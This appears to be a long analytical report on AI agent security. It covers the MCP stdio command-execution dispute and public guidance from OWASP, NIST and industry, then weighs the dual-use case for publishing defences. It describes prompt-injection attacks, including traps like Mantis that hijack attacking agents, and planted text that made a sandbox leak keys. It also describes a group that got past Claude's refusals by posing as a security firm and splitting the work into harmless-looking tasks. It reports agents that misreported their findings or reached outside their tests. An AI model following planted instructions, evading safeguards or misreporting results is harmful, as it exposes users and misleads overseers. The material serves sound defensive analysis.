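The dispute between OX Security and Anthropic concerns stdio servers, which run on the user's own computer. To start one, the host runs a command from its configuration, and the official SDKs run whatever command they receive. This is harmless if the user wrote the configuration. But some products let other people influence the configuration, for example through a web form or a prompt injection, and those people can then run commands on the machine.

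*The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, by the security company OX Security, calls this a critical flaw in MCP's architecture that developers inherit from SDKs in Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. OX reports running commands on six live platforms. It lists ten affected products, marking three as patched, six as reported and one as carrying a warning. OX asked Anthropic to fix the problem at its source by restricting the SDKs to an approved list of commands or having them start only servers declared in a manifest.

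Anthropic declined. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, OX contacted the company on 7 January 2026, and it replied that the behaviour is an explicit part of the stdio design. In OX's summary, Anthropic considers the design a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking what they pass to it.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument. This function exists to start programs, and an SDK can't determine whether a command came from the owner or from a stranger. Developers who connect a public web form to a function that runs commands have made a mistake. OX's headline figures also overstate the danger. OX cites more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but a download is at risk only if the finished product lets outsiders reach the configuration. OX sells tools that detect this pattern, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

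On the other hand, the same mistake appeared in ten products, which suggests that the SDKs make it too easy. Some developers had tried to prevent it, but OX got past the filtering in Flowise, a tool for building agents, and the list of approved commands in another product, Upsonic. flyingpenguin takes the Flowise case as proof that Anthropic can't shift the responsibility to developers.

But those two cases also weaken OX's proposal. If an approved list failed in Upsonic, a similar list in the SDKs might fail too, and in every product at once. IBM's testers found the same weakness in a proprietary agent, where approved commands could start others that weren't on the list. Allowing only servers listed in a manifest to start would be stricter, as long as outsiders couldn't edit the manifest, but it would inconvenience people who write and run their own local servers.

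Much of the disagreement is about who should bear the burden of protection. A stricter SDK would create some work for its maintainers and annoy some legitimate users, while the present arrangement requires every developer to find and guard the same dangerous function. A warning in the documentation helps only those who read it. Since most developers keep the defaults, a restricted mode that they could turn off would probably prevent more attacks than a permissive one that they have to secure. The July 2026 changelog lists no change to how local servers start, although the maintainers broke compatibility elsewhere in that revision.

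### How a default spreads, and how a fix does

Anthropic's original choices suited a program on one person's computer. Developers then used the same pattern, including the lack of a login, for servers at public web addresses. Padilla notes that popular hosting services such as Vercel and Railway give each project a public address without requiring authentication, so an operator who accepts every default can end up with a server that anyone can access.

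A default takes effect as soon as somebody uses the SDK, but a fix takes effect only after several groups have acted. A typical example is the rule that ties a token to one server, which the maintainers added to the specification in June 2025. The release notes for the TypeScript SDK, *Implementation for Spec revision 2025-06-18*, list the code that implements it. Client developers then had to update to that release, and their users had to install the new version. Authorisation servers had to issue the restricted tokens, and MCP servers had to check them. A mail server that skips the check may still accept a token meant for a weather server, even if the client follows the rule.

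Suppose that 80% of server developers adopt an SDK release with a new protection, 60% of the operators who use their servers install the update, and half of those operators turn the protection on. The protection then works on 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24% of servers. If the SDK turns it on by default and nobody turns it off, the share doubles to 48%. Even a good default would reach only the products whose developers and users had updated, contrary to OX's claim that a change in the SDKs would protect every downstream product instantly.

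The maintainers try to shorten these delays. Reyes (2026), in *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification*, reports that they finished a release candidate on 21 May and gave SDK developers ten weeks to test it. Four official SDKs supported the final version on the day of its release. But the candidate's release note, reproduced in openclaweco's *MCP*, warned that older versions might stay in use for an undetermined time. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says support is still rolling out in the company's own products.

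The maintainers also keep old features available on purpose. A policy adopted in July 2026 requires them to wait at least twelve months before removing a deprecated feature. Dynamic client registration, the source of the most common flaw in Zhou and colleagues' tests, will therefore remain in the standard until at least late July 2027. Removing it sooner would have cut off clients that had no other way to register. Authorisation servers can refuse suspicious addresses without a new revision of the standard.

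Fixes spread faster where many people depend on one supplier. Bloomberry found that Auth0 was the most popular login provider among company-run servers, so a stricter default at Auth0 would protect many operators without any action on their part. Cloudflare, which hosts MCP servers for its customers, supported the July revision from the first day. One update to a popular client such as ChatGPT or Claude can also reach a very large number of users.

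Client updates can protect honest users' tokens, but they can't keep strangers out of an open server, because an attacker can write a client that ignores the rules. Only the server's operator can restrict access, and the current specification still lets them leave the server open.

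## Public guidance from OWASP, NIST and industry

An operator who follows the MCP specification can check who is calling a server, but the specification doesn't cover which tools an agent should have. Companies look for that advice in public guidance, such as risk lists, government practices and papers from industry groups. Attackers learn little from this guidance because it describes defences in general terms. It is harder to tell whether it changes what companies build.

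### Least privilege, from a blog post to an audit

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. For agents, part of the idea came from a June 2025 blog post in which Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. A prompt injection may be able to make an agent with all three leak the private data. In October 2025 Meta proposed that an agent should not have all three at once.

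The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) applies both ideas to an email agent. The Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper suggests letting the agent process mail only from trusted senders, limiting how much of the inbox it can access, or letting it write only to approved recipients. Each option restricts a different capability and makes the agent less useful. A developer who chose the third could enforce it with a policy engine, such as the one in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit.

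OWASP lists tool misuse and privilege abuse among the risks for agents, and recommends least privilege for tools as a control. Auth0, which sells login services, describes privilege abuse as an agent borrowing too much power or using old credentials. A security team can use OWASP's list to learn what to look for, but it still has to work out which permissions its own assistant needs.

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Its first item is to limit an agent's access to what its tasks require, with a reference to PR.AA-05, the entry on access permissions in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. A company that already reviews its employees' permissions under that entry can add its agents to the same review.

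Pillsbury, an American law firm, reads NIST's work on agents as a sign of growing federal interest in interoperability and identity management. Some customers will probably write NIST's advice into their contracts, though this is an inference. For example, a customer might require the supplier of an email assistant to issue read-only tokens unless the owner has asked the assistant to send something. An auditor could then compare the tokens with the contract. The October practices also recommend independent auditors, and a good one would both read the policy and try to send mail with a read-only token.

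The least privilege an agent needs depends on the task, as Christodorescu and colleagues noted, but a contract usually fixes permissions in advance, so they have to cover every task the customer might want. This suggests that a company can pass an audit on least privilege while its assistant has far more access than most of its tasks need. The Forum lists "adaptive least privilege" as an open research question. Under this approach, an agent gets each permission only when it needs it and loses it straight afterwards, which the Forum says is awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

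### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 as a companion to its older list for language-model applications. OWASP (2025) reports that the work took more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists an expert review board with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, AWS, Cisco, Oracle and the security company Zenity, among others. National cybersecurity agencies also commented.

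The table gives the ten entries in OWASP's order, with the cases that Sotiropoulos and colleagues named at the launch.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Case named |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions change what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with leaked, old or excessive credentials | None |
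| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Attackers tamper with outside tools or agents | GitHub MCP exploit |
| Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code | AutoGPT |
| Memory and context poisoning | Planted information changes the agent's later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | None |
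| Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems | None |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A polished explanation persuades someone to approve harm | None |
| Rogue agents | The agent conceals its actions or follows aims of its own | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that these risks are not theoretical, but they named cases for only six of the ten. The order seems to rest largely on expert judgement. OWASP's August 2026 list for language-model applications has a firmer basis, because its contributors compared their rankings with thousands of recorded incidents (OWASP, 2026). Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, said there that expert opinion and the incident record matched most clearly on excessive agency, the third-ranked risk, in which agents have more power than they need. That is some support for least privilege, though Bargury's company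 sells agent security. Prompt injection kept first place despite relatively few recorded cases, so judgement still seems to have strongly influenced the ranking. OWASP has not revised the agentic list in this way, and was still offering the first edition in early December 2026.

OWASP itself maps products to its guidance. It publishes a quarterly survey of open-source and commercial tools for agent security, and in September 2026 it announced an expanded directory. Vendors also use OWASP's list to describe what they sell. When the security companies HUMAN and Lasso endorsed it, each promoted its own approach to controlling agents in the same statement. AWS and Microsoft refer to OWASP's earlier catalogue of agent threats or build it into products, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, and NVIDIA cites OWASP's guide to threat modelling.

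A map like this helps a buyer find products but not judge them. It could list both a filter and an architecture like CaMeL under goal hijack, even though persistent attackers get past most filters. To compare them, the buyer would need to know how each performed against an adaptive attacker.

In September 2026, OWASP announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. It hopes the standard will turn its advice into rules that software enforces while an agent runs. OWASP also highlighted a "crosswalk" that links its guidance to other security and compliance frameworks, which should make it easier to find a catalogued control for a named risk.

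### NIST's requests, comments and drafts

NIST's agent work comes from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the name changed because of an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. The new wording doesn't mean that the Center's guidance covers only systems more capable than people.

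The Center first invited comments on the security of agents through a notice in the Federal Register (2026), and NIST (2026) said the responses would inform voluntary guidelines. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) then set out a wider programme to support industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent identity and authentication. The programme included a concept paper on identity and authorisation.

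Identity is a problem because an agent acts for somebody else. If the email assistant logs in with its owner's credentials, the mail server may be unable to tell whether the assistant or the owner made a request. The Forum notes that existing login systems, including OAuth, assume an application that behaves predictably and a single authenticated user or machine. An agent is less predictable and may pass work to other agents.

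| Date in 2026 | Step | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Request for information on securing agents | Comments closed on 9 March |
| 17 February | Launch of the AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST has invited comments and listening sessions |
| 2 April | Deadline for comments on the identity concept paper | Comments closed |
| 18 May | Summary of the comments on agent security | Published |
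| 16 October | Ten practices for incidents in training and testing | Version 1.0, voluntary |
| 9 November | Taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and defences | Draft |

The Technology Policy Institute counted more than 80 substantive comments on NIST's request for information about securing AI agents (*Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026*, 2026). In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting, though these findings don't settle how much. They suggested that the government offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

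One dispute was over what counts as security. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) calls NIST's approach "dangerously incomplete" because a technically secure agent can still cause catastrophic harm through its behaviour. The Box Commons wants NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a separate field. The criticism is a little unfair, because NIST's original request had also asked about models that do harm without an attacker, for instance by pursuing the wrong objective. But it identifies a real gap in least privilege, since an assistant with permission to send mail can send a disastrous message without exceeding its permissions.

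NIST has since moved some way towards this view. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that, after a workshop with more than 400 participants, the agency plans to update its main guide to handling security incidents. NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

### The October practices

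The ten October practices already address what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The definition excludes prompt injection, because the agencies treat an action planted by an attacker as instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. If a stranger's email made the assistant forward tax documents, that would be an ordinary security incident. Least privilege and a strict list of permitted network addresses would limit the damage in either case.

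The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations, and to test their controls before relying on them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes the later stages, which include checking that every layer of containment works before restarting an agent. One suggestion is to place canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds. As with Swire's hidden cameras, a company can say that it uses canaries but keep their locations private.

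In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had reached outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October practices leave the victims of such incidents exposed. A shared containment baseline would probably have helped in some of these cases, though this is an inference from the practices, not a finding about any particular test. A strict list of permitted addresses blocks connections to any organisation not on it, and a trial run can reveal that a test machine is still online. But the companies presumably meant to contain their models already, and operators can misconfigure a standard control as easily as one they designed themselves. Most of the benefit would therefore come from having someone outside the test team check the controls before the test. The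 practices also recommend a channel for reports from affected outsiders, but a victim can't insist on one because the practices are voluntary.

The November draft could also help developers report their tests more clearly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks partly by what the attacker knows and can do. If developers adopted those terms, a buyer could more easily tell whether a filter's low attack success rate was measured against a fixed test set or against an attacker who knew the design.

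### The Forum's brief and the Schmidt Sciences roadmap

A year before the Forum's brief, a workshop of researchers tried to list what agent security still lacked. Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) reported the results in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, written for the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the research institute RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. One of their main requests was a common reference architecture like the OSI model, which divides network communication into seven layers, from the physical cable to the application. With such a model, engineers from different companies can say which layer an attack uses and compare defences at that layer.

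Nichols and colleagues admit that agents are harder to divide. An agent's parts include a model, memory, tools and a planner, but these don't form a neat hierarchy, and developers keep adding new ones. For example, the email assistant's planner may both read and write its memory, so neither is clearly above the other. Nichols and colleagues propose that experts compare several candidate architectures, and think that adoption may require incentives or regulation.

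They also wanted a secure open protocol for agents, because competing companies had little incentive to put security first. The field was so unsettled that two open-source projects had each named their protocol ACP. MCP has since become widespread, but the scans of its servers support the Forum's later observation that such controls depend on how carefully people implement them.

The Forum's brief, published on 3 June 2026, mostly describes what developers already do. It sorts defences into four layers (the model, system controls, the harness and the tools) and divides responsibility among developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, outside services and users. It favours fixed limits outside the model's reasoning, with filters as a supplement. It doesn't propose a binding standard or an adoption deadline for members.

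Both documents give the same reason that least privilege is difficult. Nichols and colleagues explain that an operating system controls access to files, processes and ports, but has no information about why an agent needs them. An agent may need a file for one request but not the next. The Forum's adaptive least privilege might solve this, but it needs a reliable way to decide what each request requires.

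The Forum's four layers are a rough grouping, less detailed than the map Nichols and colleagues wanted. OWASP sorts by risk and NIST's draft sorts by type of attack, so by late 2026 a security team could encounter at least three ways of dividing the subject. OWASP's crosswalk helps people translate between frameworks, but the need for it suggests that a common architecture is still some way off.

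### What firms publish and what they keep

The Frontier Model Forum says its brief draws on discussions among security experts inside and outside the group. Its footnotes cite only public sources, including research papers, OWASP's list and Anthropic's comment to NIST. The brief takes one practice from that comment, which is to connect agents to outside tools through a directory of vetted ones. Users can still add other tools and test them in a sandbox before giving them real data.

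The brief contains no attack success rates from members' products, blocking thresholds or detection rules. It notes that restrictions can make an agent less useful but doesn't quantify the loss, although CaMeL's developers had published such figures. Members probably know much more than the brief contains, but this is an inference, and the Forum doesn't say what they share only with one another.

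Swire's model supports keeping some of this private, such as detection rules for a current attack, which members can share with each other. The case for withholding success rates is weaker, because an attacker can measure a product's weaknesses by attacking it, while most customers can't afford to run those tests. A group of leading developers could publish comparable results from adaptive tests without revealing the attacks. Smaller competitors and companies choosing an agent would have something more useful than a list of recommended layers.

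### Standards fixed too early

Nichols and colleagues warn that developers are redesigning agents so quickly that knowledge of how to test them can soon become obsolete. A standard written now could commit companies to a defence that later fails. Suppose regulators had required a prompt-injection filter in 2024 and accepted any that passed a fixed test. Companies would have spent money on filters that adaptive attackers defeated a year later, and might have had less left for sandboxes.

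Earlier standards show how long a poor choice can last. Infrastructure operators were still relying on TETRA's weakened encryption nearly three decades after ETSI standardised it, although the weakness came from export rules rather than haste. Censys found MCP servers that still reported the protocol's original revision, which required no authentication, more than a year after its replacement came out.

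But developers don't wait for a standard before they choose defaults. MCP might have had more open servers, and no common login, if its maintainers had waited for the technology to settle. A sensible compromise is to standardise the result early and leave the method open. The October practices roughly follow this approach, and the agencies expect new technical solutions to change the details. But the guidance is vague as a result. It recommends strict network lists "where possible", and an auditor would find it hard to fail a company that said it couldn't use them.

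### Compliance without security

A company can also follow a standard and remain insecure. Every MCP server with OAuth that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one flaw. Nichols and colleagues cite a survey of 4,000 IT companies in which only 18% had implemented every element of zero trust. This approach checks each request instead of trusting whatever is inside the company's network. A company that has adopted only part of it may still say it follows zero trust.

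Least privilege for tools is especially easy to reduce to a checklist. An assistant with 20 tools has 20 sets of permissions for an auditor to review. It also has 190 pairs of tools, and a pair can be dangerous even if each tool's permissions are reasonable. To find such pairs, an auditor has to examine what the agent can do in sequence, which takes longer and costs more.

Human approval has a similar weakness. A contract can require the owner to confirm every outgoing message, and the logs will record each confirmation, but the Forum warns that people may click through such requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. Auditors could test for this by planting a few requests that an attentive owner should refuse and counting how many the owner approves.

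### Who writes the guidance

Large companies and security vendors are heavily involved in all of these projects. OWASP's review board included staff from Microsoft, AWS, Cisco and Oracle, and vendors sponsor its work. One of the roadmap's three authors worked for Palo Alto Networks. NIST describes its approach as industry-led, and one of its stated aims is "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Members of a task group in NIST's industry consortium commented on the October practices.

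These people have experience that the guidance needs, and nothing in the public record shows that a company changed an entry to suit its products. A subtler risk is that customers could turn the guidance into contract terms that exclude small firms. A large developer can easily afford external auditors and single-use test machines, but a firm with two employees may not be able to. A directory of vetted tools protects users but gives whoever runs it some power over which tools succeed. That power is smaller if users can add their own tools, as the Forum's brief describes.

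Open consultation partly guards against companies having too much influence over the guidance. The Box Commons could challenge NIST's whole approach in a public comment, and OWASP revised an early public draft of its agentic list in response to comments. But attending a year of working groups takes much more time than writing one comment, so companies that can spare staff for those meetings have more chances to influence the wording.

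## Published defences in the hands of attackers

Criminals can read public guidance as easily as auditors can, and download the sandboxes, filters and patterns it recommends. Many of them now run AI agents, which have the same weaknesses as anyone else's. An attacking agent may follow instructions planted by a stranger, give away its keys, or report success when it has failed. A design that corrects these faults in a company's email assistant may also correct them in an agent that breaks into companies. This is the strongest dual-use argument against publication, because it applies even to a flawless design. A thief could learn almost nothing from CaMeL about how to attack other people's agents, but could still use it to protect their own.

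Publication can help attackers avoid a defence, strengthen their own agents, or coordinate many agents at once. Attackers avoided a filter in the tests where they had read its code. A decoy's source code mostly helps them avoid the defence, a filter mostly helps them strengthen their agents, and a protocol mostly helps them coordinate, so a release that helps attackers in one way may not help them in the others.

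### Planting text for the attacker's agent

When attackers' agents become harder to manipulate, defences that rely on misleading them become less effective. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) used prompt injection as a defence. Their open-source tool, Mantis, ran decoys beside a computer's real services, such as a file server that let anyone in or a login page with an obvious flaw. When an agent broke into a decoy, Mantis added text to the reply that was hidden from human viewers. It waited for the break-in because that confirmed the visitor's bad intentions, and because agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress.

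The "tarpit" version of the planted text sent the agent into a fake file system with endless folders, where the agent used up time and money. The "counterstrike" version led the agent to give the defender control of the attacker's machine.

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis against three attacking agents, which ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and repeated each set-up ten times. The targets were three practice machines that their supplier rated "very easy". The best agent broke into the undefended machines about 95% of the time. With Mantis running, the attackers succeeded in under 3% of runs, and the planted text worked as intended in about 95% of them.

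Testing Mantis on easy machines was sensible, because an agent could break into one in five or six actions, which left the decoy little time to work. On two harder machines, the best agent failed in every undefended trial, so a test there couldn't have shown whether Mantis was protecting them. Mantis mostly failed when an agent couldn't get into the decoy and moved on to a real service before receiving any planted text. The results only cover the agents and models of 2024.

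### How far injection defences blunt the traps

In *Cybersecurity AI*, the closest test of the dual-use argument, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) attacked CAI, a framework for agents that find and exploit security flaws. They planted text on web servers that the agent was testing, and all 14 variants worked, even though CAI already labelled outside text as data. They then added four layers of defence and reported that none of the attacks succeeded, with a delay of under 12 milliseconds and false alarms in fewer than 0.1% of cases. They put the fixes online, so criminals who use CAI for break-ins can have the same protection.

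Their result of zero is probably too optimistic, since they tested their own defence against attacks they had already developed. Adaptive attackers broke most of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, and a defender who plants text can adapt too. However, the defender is in a worse position than those researchers were, because an agent may visit the trap only once and the defender can see only what it does to the trap. The best the defender can do is practise beforehand on publicly available attacking agents.

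A calculation with partly invented numbers illustrates how much protection could be lost. Suppose a trap stops 95% of ordinary attacking agents, and hardening an agent against injections cuts that rate tenfold, to 9.5%. (Training a model to resist injections had roughly that effect in *SecPO*, though on honest agents.) If a tenth of attackers harden their agents, the trap still stops about 86% of attacks. If half do, it stops about 52%, and if all do, only 9.5%. If attackers widely adopted injection defences, Mantis could lose most of its protective effect.

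But attackers don't need to read about these defences to benefit from them. OpenAI and other companies train their models to resist planted text, and anyone who rents such a model gets that resistance too. Mantis would probably have become less successful even if every paper on injection defences had stayed secret. To prevent that, the companies would have had to stop training their models this way, which would have left legitimate email assistants easier to hijack.

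Some published designs also suit attackers poorly. An attacking agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so CaMeL would suit it as poorly as it suits a programming agent. The patterns with the strongest guarantees are therefore likely to be less useful to an attacker's agent than to an assistant that sends a user's calendar to their boss.

Sandboxes are more useful to attackers. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledged that the counterstrike would do little harm to a well-sandboxed attacker. But a sandbox doesn't help an agent lost in endless folders, and many companies could never have used the counterstrike anyway, because it was legally and ethically doubtful. Placeholder keys would also help a criminal. One attack on CAI made the agent reveal its real keys, and it would have obtained nothing useful if the agent had held only placeholders.

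Ordinary engineering can also make an agent more robust. The tarpit cost attackers most when their agent kept copying long folder listings back into its prompt. It cost them less when the agent summarised its earlier results, and least when the agent cut off long text. Neither feature was a security design, and developers would have published both as ways to save money.

### Traps that do not depend on injection

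Defenders have responded by building traps that work on agents that ignore planted instructions. *Rouxii* (2026) describes work by Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, who reported protecting all eleven of their practice machines, mostly by exploiting weaknesses of language models other than prompt injection, such as biases and limited memory. *Optional Traps* (2026) uses ordinary fake files and a fake credential, so the defence doesn't depend on how a particular model treats planted text. Its experiments also include a machine with the same security improvements but no decoys, to separate the effect of deception from that of fixing a real weakness. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design that lures attackers into an isolated environment.

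*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), which shares two of Mantis's three authors, also moves in this direction. It describes traps meant to identify the model and harness behind an attack. The traps offer something the attacker wants, such as credentials, but first require it to fill in a form. For example, a fake deployment service might demand a written record of the proposed change. Different models write such records differently, so the defender can compare the text with samples from known models.

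The researchers measure how revealing a question is by the average total variation distance between the attacking agents' answers, which is 0 if every agent answers in the same way and 1 if no two agents' answers ever overlap. Suppose 80% of one model's records mention how to undo the change, compared with 30% of another's. The distance between the two models on that detail is 0.5. A defender who initially thought them equally likely would guess the right one 75% of the time from that detail alone, and more often with additional details.

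With 15 candidate models, the method identified the right one in 90% to 92% of cases on two traps. In a separate test with four harnesses, it identified the right one in 92% of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, their stated names became unreliable, but their writing still gave useful clues. These figures assume the attacker is using one of the candidates, and identifying an attacker doesn't stop the attack.

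The harness test also uses one published defence against attackers who borrow it. Some harnesses mask secrets in a tool's output before the model reads it. If an agent tries to log in with a masked password, the defender learns something about which harness it is using. A criminal who runs a popular open-source harness gets its protections but is also easier to recognise.

Publishing the details of a trap can weaken it by showing attackers what to avoid. According to *Say Shibboleth*, the attacking agent in *Rouxii* correctly identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when its prompt described their telltale signs, and 19% of the time when it didn't.

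Publishing only the fact that traps exist may instead hinder attackers. *Rouxii* cites the Tularosa study, in which 130 professional security testers attacked a network. Those warned of possible deception made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't reliably tell which machines were decoys. Nobody has shown that AI agents react to such a warning in the same way. Still, the study is another reason to treat decoys like canaries, announcing their use but not their locations.

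### What attackers have actually used

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of a real operation. In September 2025 the company detected a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as exploiting a flaw or using stolen credentials.

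| Component | What GTG-1002 used | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude | A commercial service |
| Harness | Claude Code | A commercial product |
| Connections to tools | Model Context Protocol servers | An open standard |
| Attack tools | Network scanners, password crackers, and programs for attacking databases and analysing software | Mostly open source |
| Coordination | A framework that divided the work, recorded progress and combined the results | The group's own work |

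MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues attackers' methods, also lists the attack tools as open source. Of the three gains, this case therefore best supports coordination. The group's own programming went mainly into connecting existing tools, and a published protocol, MCP, presumably made that easier. But withholding security designs for agents would not have kept MCP from the group, and a state-sponsored group could have written its own connections.

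None of the components Anthropic lists is a published defence for agents, which suggests that the campaign didn't depend on such defences. The group may still have used some, because Anthropic could see what happened on Claude but not every program on the attackers' computers. The group got past the model's refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by dividing the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually.

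The group's main technical problem was Claude's inaccuracy, which security designs also don't solve. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Neither a sandbox nor CaMeL makes a model more accurate. Human approval would help, but the group was already using it. The dual-use argument is stronger for research that makes agents more reliable in general, and developers will publish much of that research for commercial reasons.

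Incidents since then suggest that the necessary software has become easier to get. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026. Some groups built their own attack frameworks, while others used public ones such as PentAGI, which anyone can download and which automate much of the same work. In one operation, which Anthropic attributes to Chinese-speaking operators, a lead agent divided work among many others and kept shared records of targets and stolen credentials. Anthropic says none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. *Say Shibboleth* cites another case, in which investigators at Palo Alto Networks found that an attacker had combined the DeepSeek model with Hermes Agent, a general-purpose harness.

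Coordination seems to matter more to attackers than it used to. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. A published security design could help attackers coordinate their agents in one way. If a defender's trap deceives one agent in an attacker's group, that agent may pass false instructions to the others, and the fix that Peters-Gill and colleagues published for teams of agents would make this harder. No incident report mentions an attacker who needed this fix.

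The 2026 report also describes an attack on an AI vendor that lacked such defences. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in the vendor's automated testing sandbox, which then leaked the keys it held for several companies' models. The criminal then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days with similar methods. Placeholder keys, which several open-source sandboxes provide, would probably have prevented the theft. In this case the victim had much more to gain from a published defence than the attacker did.

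### Releasing an attacking agent

Researchers also publish agents that attack. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) audits papers that introduced such agents, and its 2026 revision covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026. Researchers released the source code for 21 of them (39%) and included the agent's prompts without the full code in another six. For four, they withheld the code or restricted access to it for security reasons. The remaining 23 papers contain no statement about code availability, so the true share with public code could be higher than 39%.

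The audit found that 57% of the papers acknowledged the risk of misuse, but only 15% reported a specific measure against it. By contrast, 91% described how the researchers had protected their own experiment, for instance by running it in a sandbox. Such measures don't protect the public, because someone who downloads the agent can remove them. In nine papers, the researchers had got round a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's maker. (Happe and Cito judged only what the papers reported, so some researchers may have done more than they wrote down.)

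Withholding code was not a reliable sign of caution. Of the papers that released code or prompts, 70% acknowledged the risk of misuse, compared with 44% of the rest, and 41% offered defenders at least general advice or another countermeasure, compared with 26%. Some researchers probably kept their code private for ordinary reasons, such as not having tidied it up.

Publishing an attacking agent helps criminals much more than publishing a filter that makes such an agent harder to mislead. Criminals can use the agent against a victim immediately, and it improves whenever they connect it to a better model. The filter helps them only if they already have an attacking agent and the victim has set a trap for it. It would therefore be inconsistent to release the agent but withhold the filter on dual-use grounds.

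Publishing attacking agents can also help defenders. Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis on the only three they could find with public code, one of which Happe and Cito had developed. They asked two other teams for their agents, but neither could share its code at the time. If nobody had released an attacking agent, outsiders would have had to build their own before they could test a trap like Mantis. This is an argument for giving such agents to researchers, but not necessarily to everyone.

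### Sharing with a chosen few

A builder worried about attackers can share a defence privately instead of publishing it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing (2026) restricts access, though to a capable model rather than a defence. Most of the reasons for restricting such a model apply poorly to a defensive design.

An attacker can use a model that finds and exploits flaws to break into systems, but can't use a sandbox or an approval rule that way. A company can also run a model on its own servers, watch how people use it and withdraw access from anyone who misuses it. It has no such control over a design once somebody has copied the code or understood the idea, unless the defence runs as a hosted service, such as a filter whose weights never leave the company.

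Restricting a model can also give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. This reason applies to some defensive material, such as detection rules for a current attack. A builder who discovers a gap in a published architecture might also tell the companies that use it before disclosing the gap publicly. But a sound pattern has no flaw to repair before publication, so delay mostly means that fewer agents have it.

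The biggest difference is in who needs access. If the maintainers of a popular program use a restricted model to find a flaw, they can send the repair to millions of people who have never used the model. A security pattern protects only the agents whose developers have built it in. It makes sense to show a pattern early to the makers of a few popular harnesses, because they could reach many users by building it in and switching it on by default. But early access for them wouldn't reach companies that write their own harnesses or the operators of thousands of MCP servers, who, like Swire's third-party users, are not on any list of people to notify.

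A group large enough to include many honest developers wouldn't keep a design private for long. Suppose each member has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with 50 members and about 63% with 1,000. After a leak, attackers might have the design while many honest developers outside the group still don't.

Restricted access also attracts attackers. Anthropic reports that some groups target AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes to try to reach restricted models. The criminal who stole keys from the testing sandbox tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. This is some evidence that restrictions can work for a model on a company's own servers, but little evidence that they would work for a design document stored on the computers of 1,000 companies.

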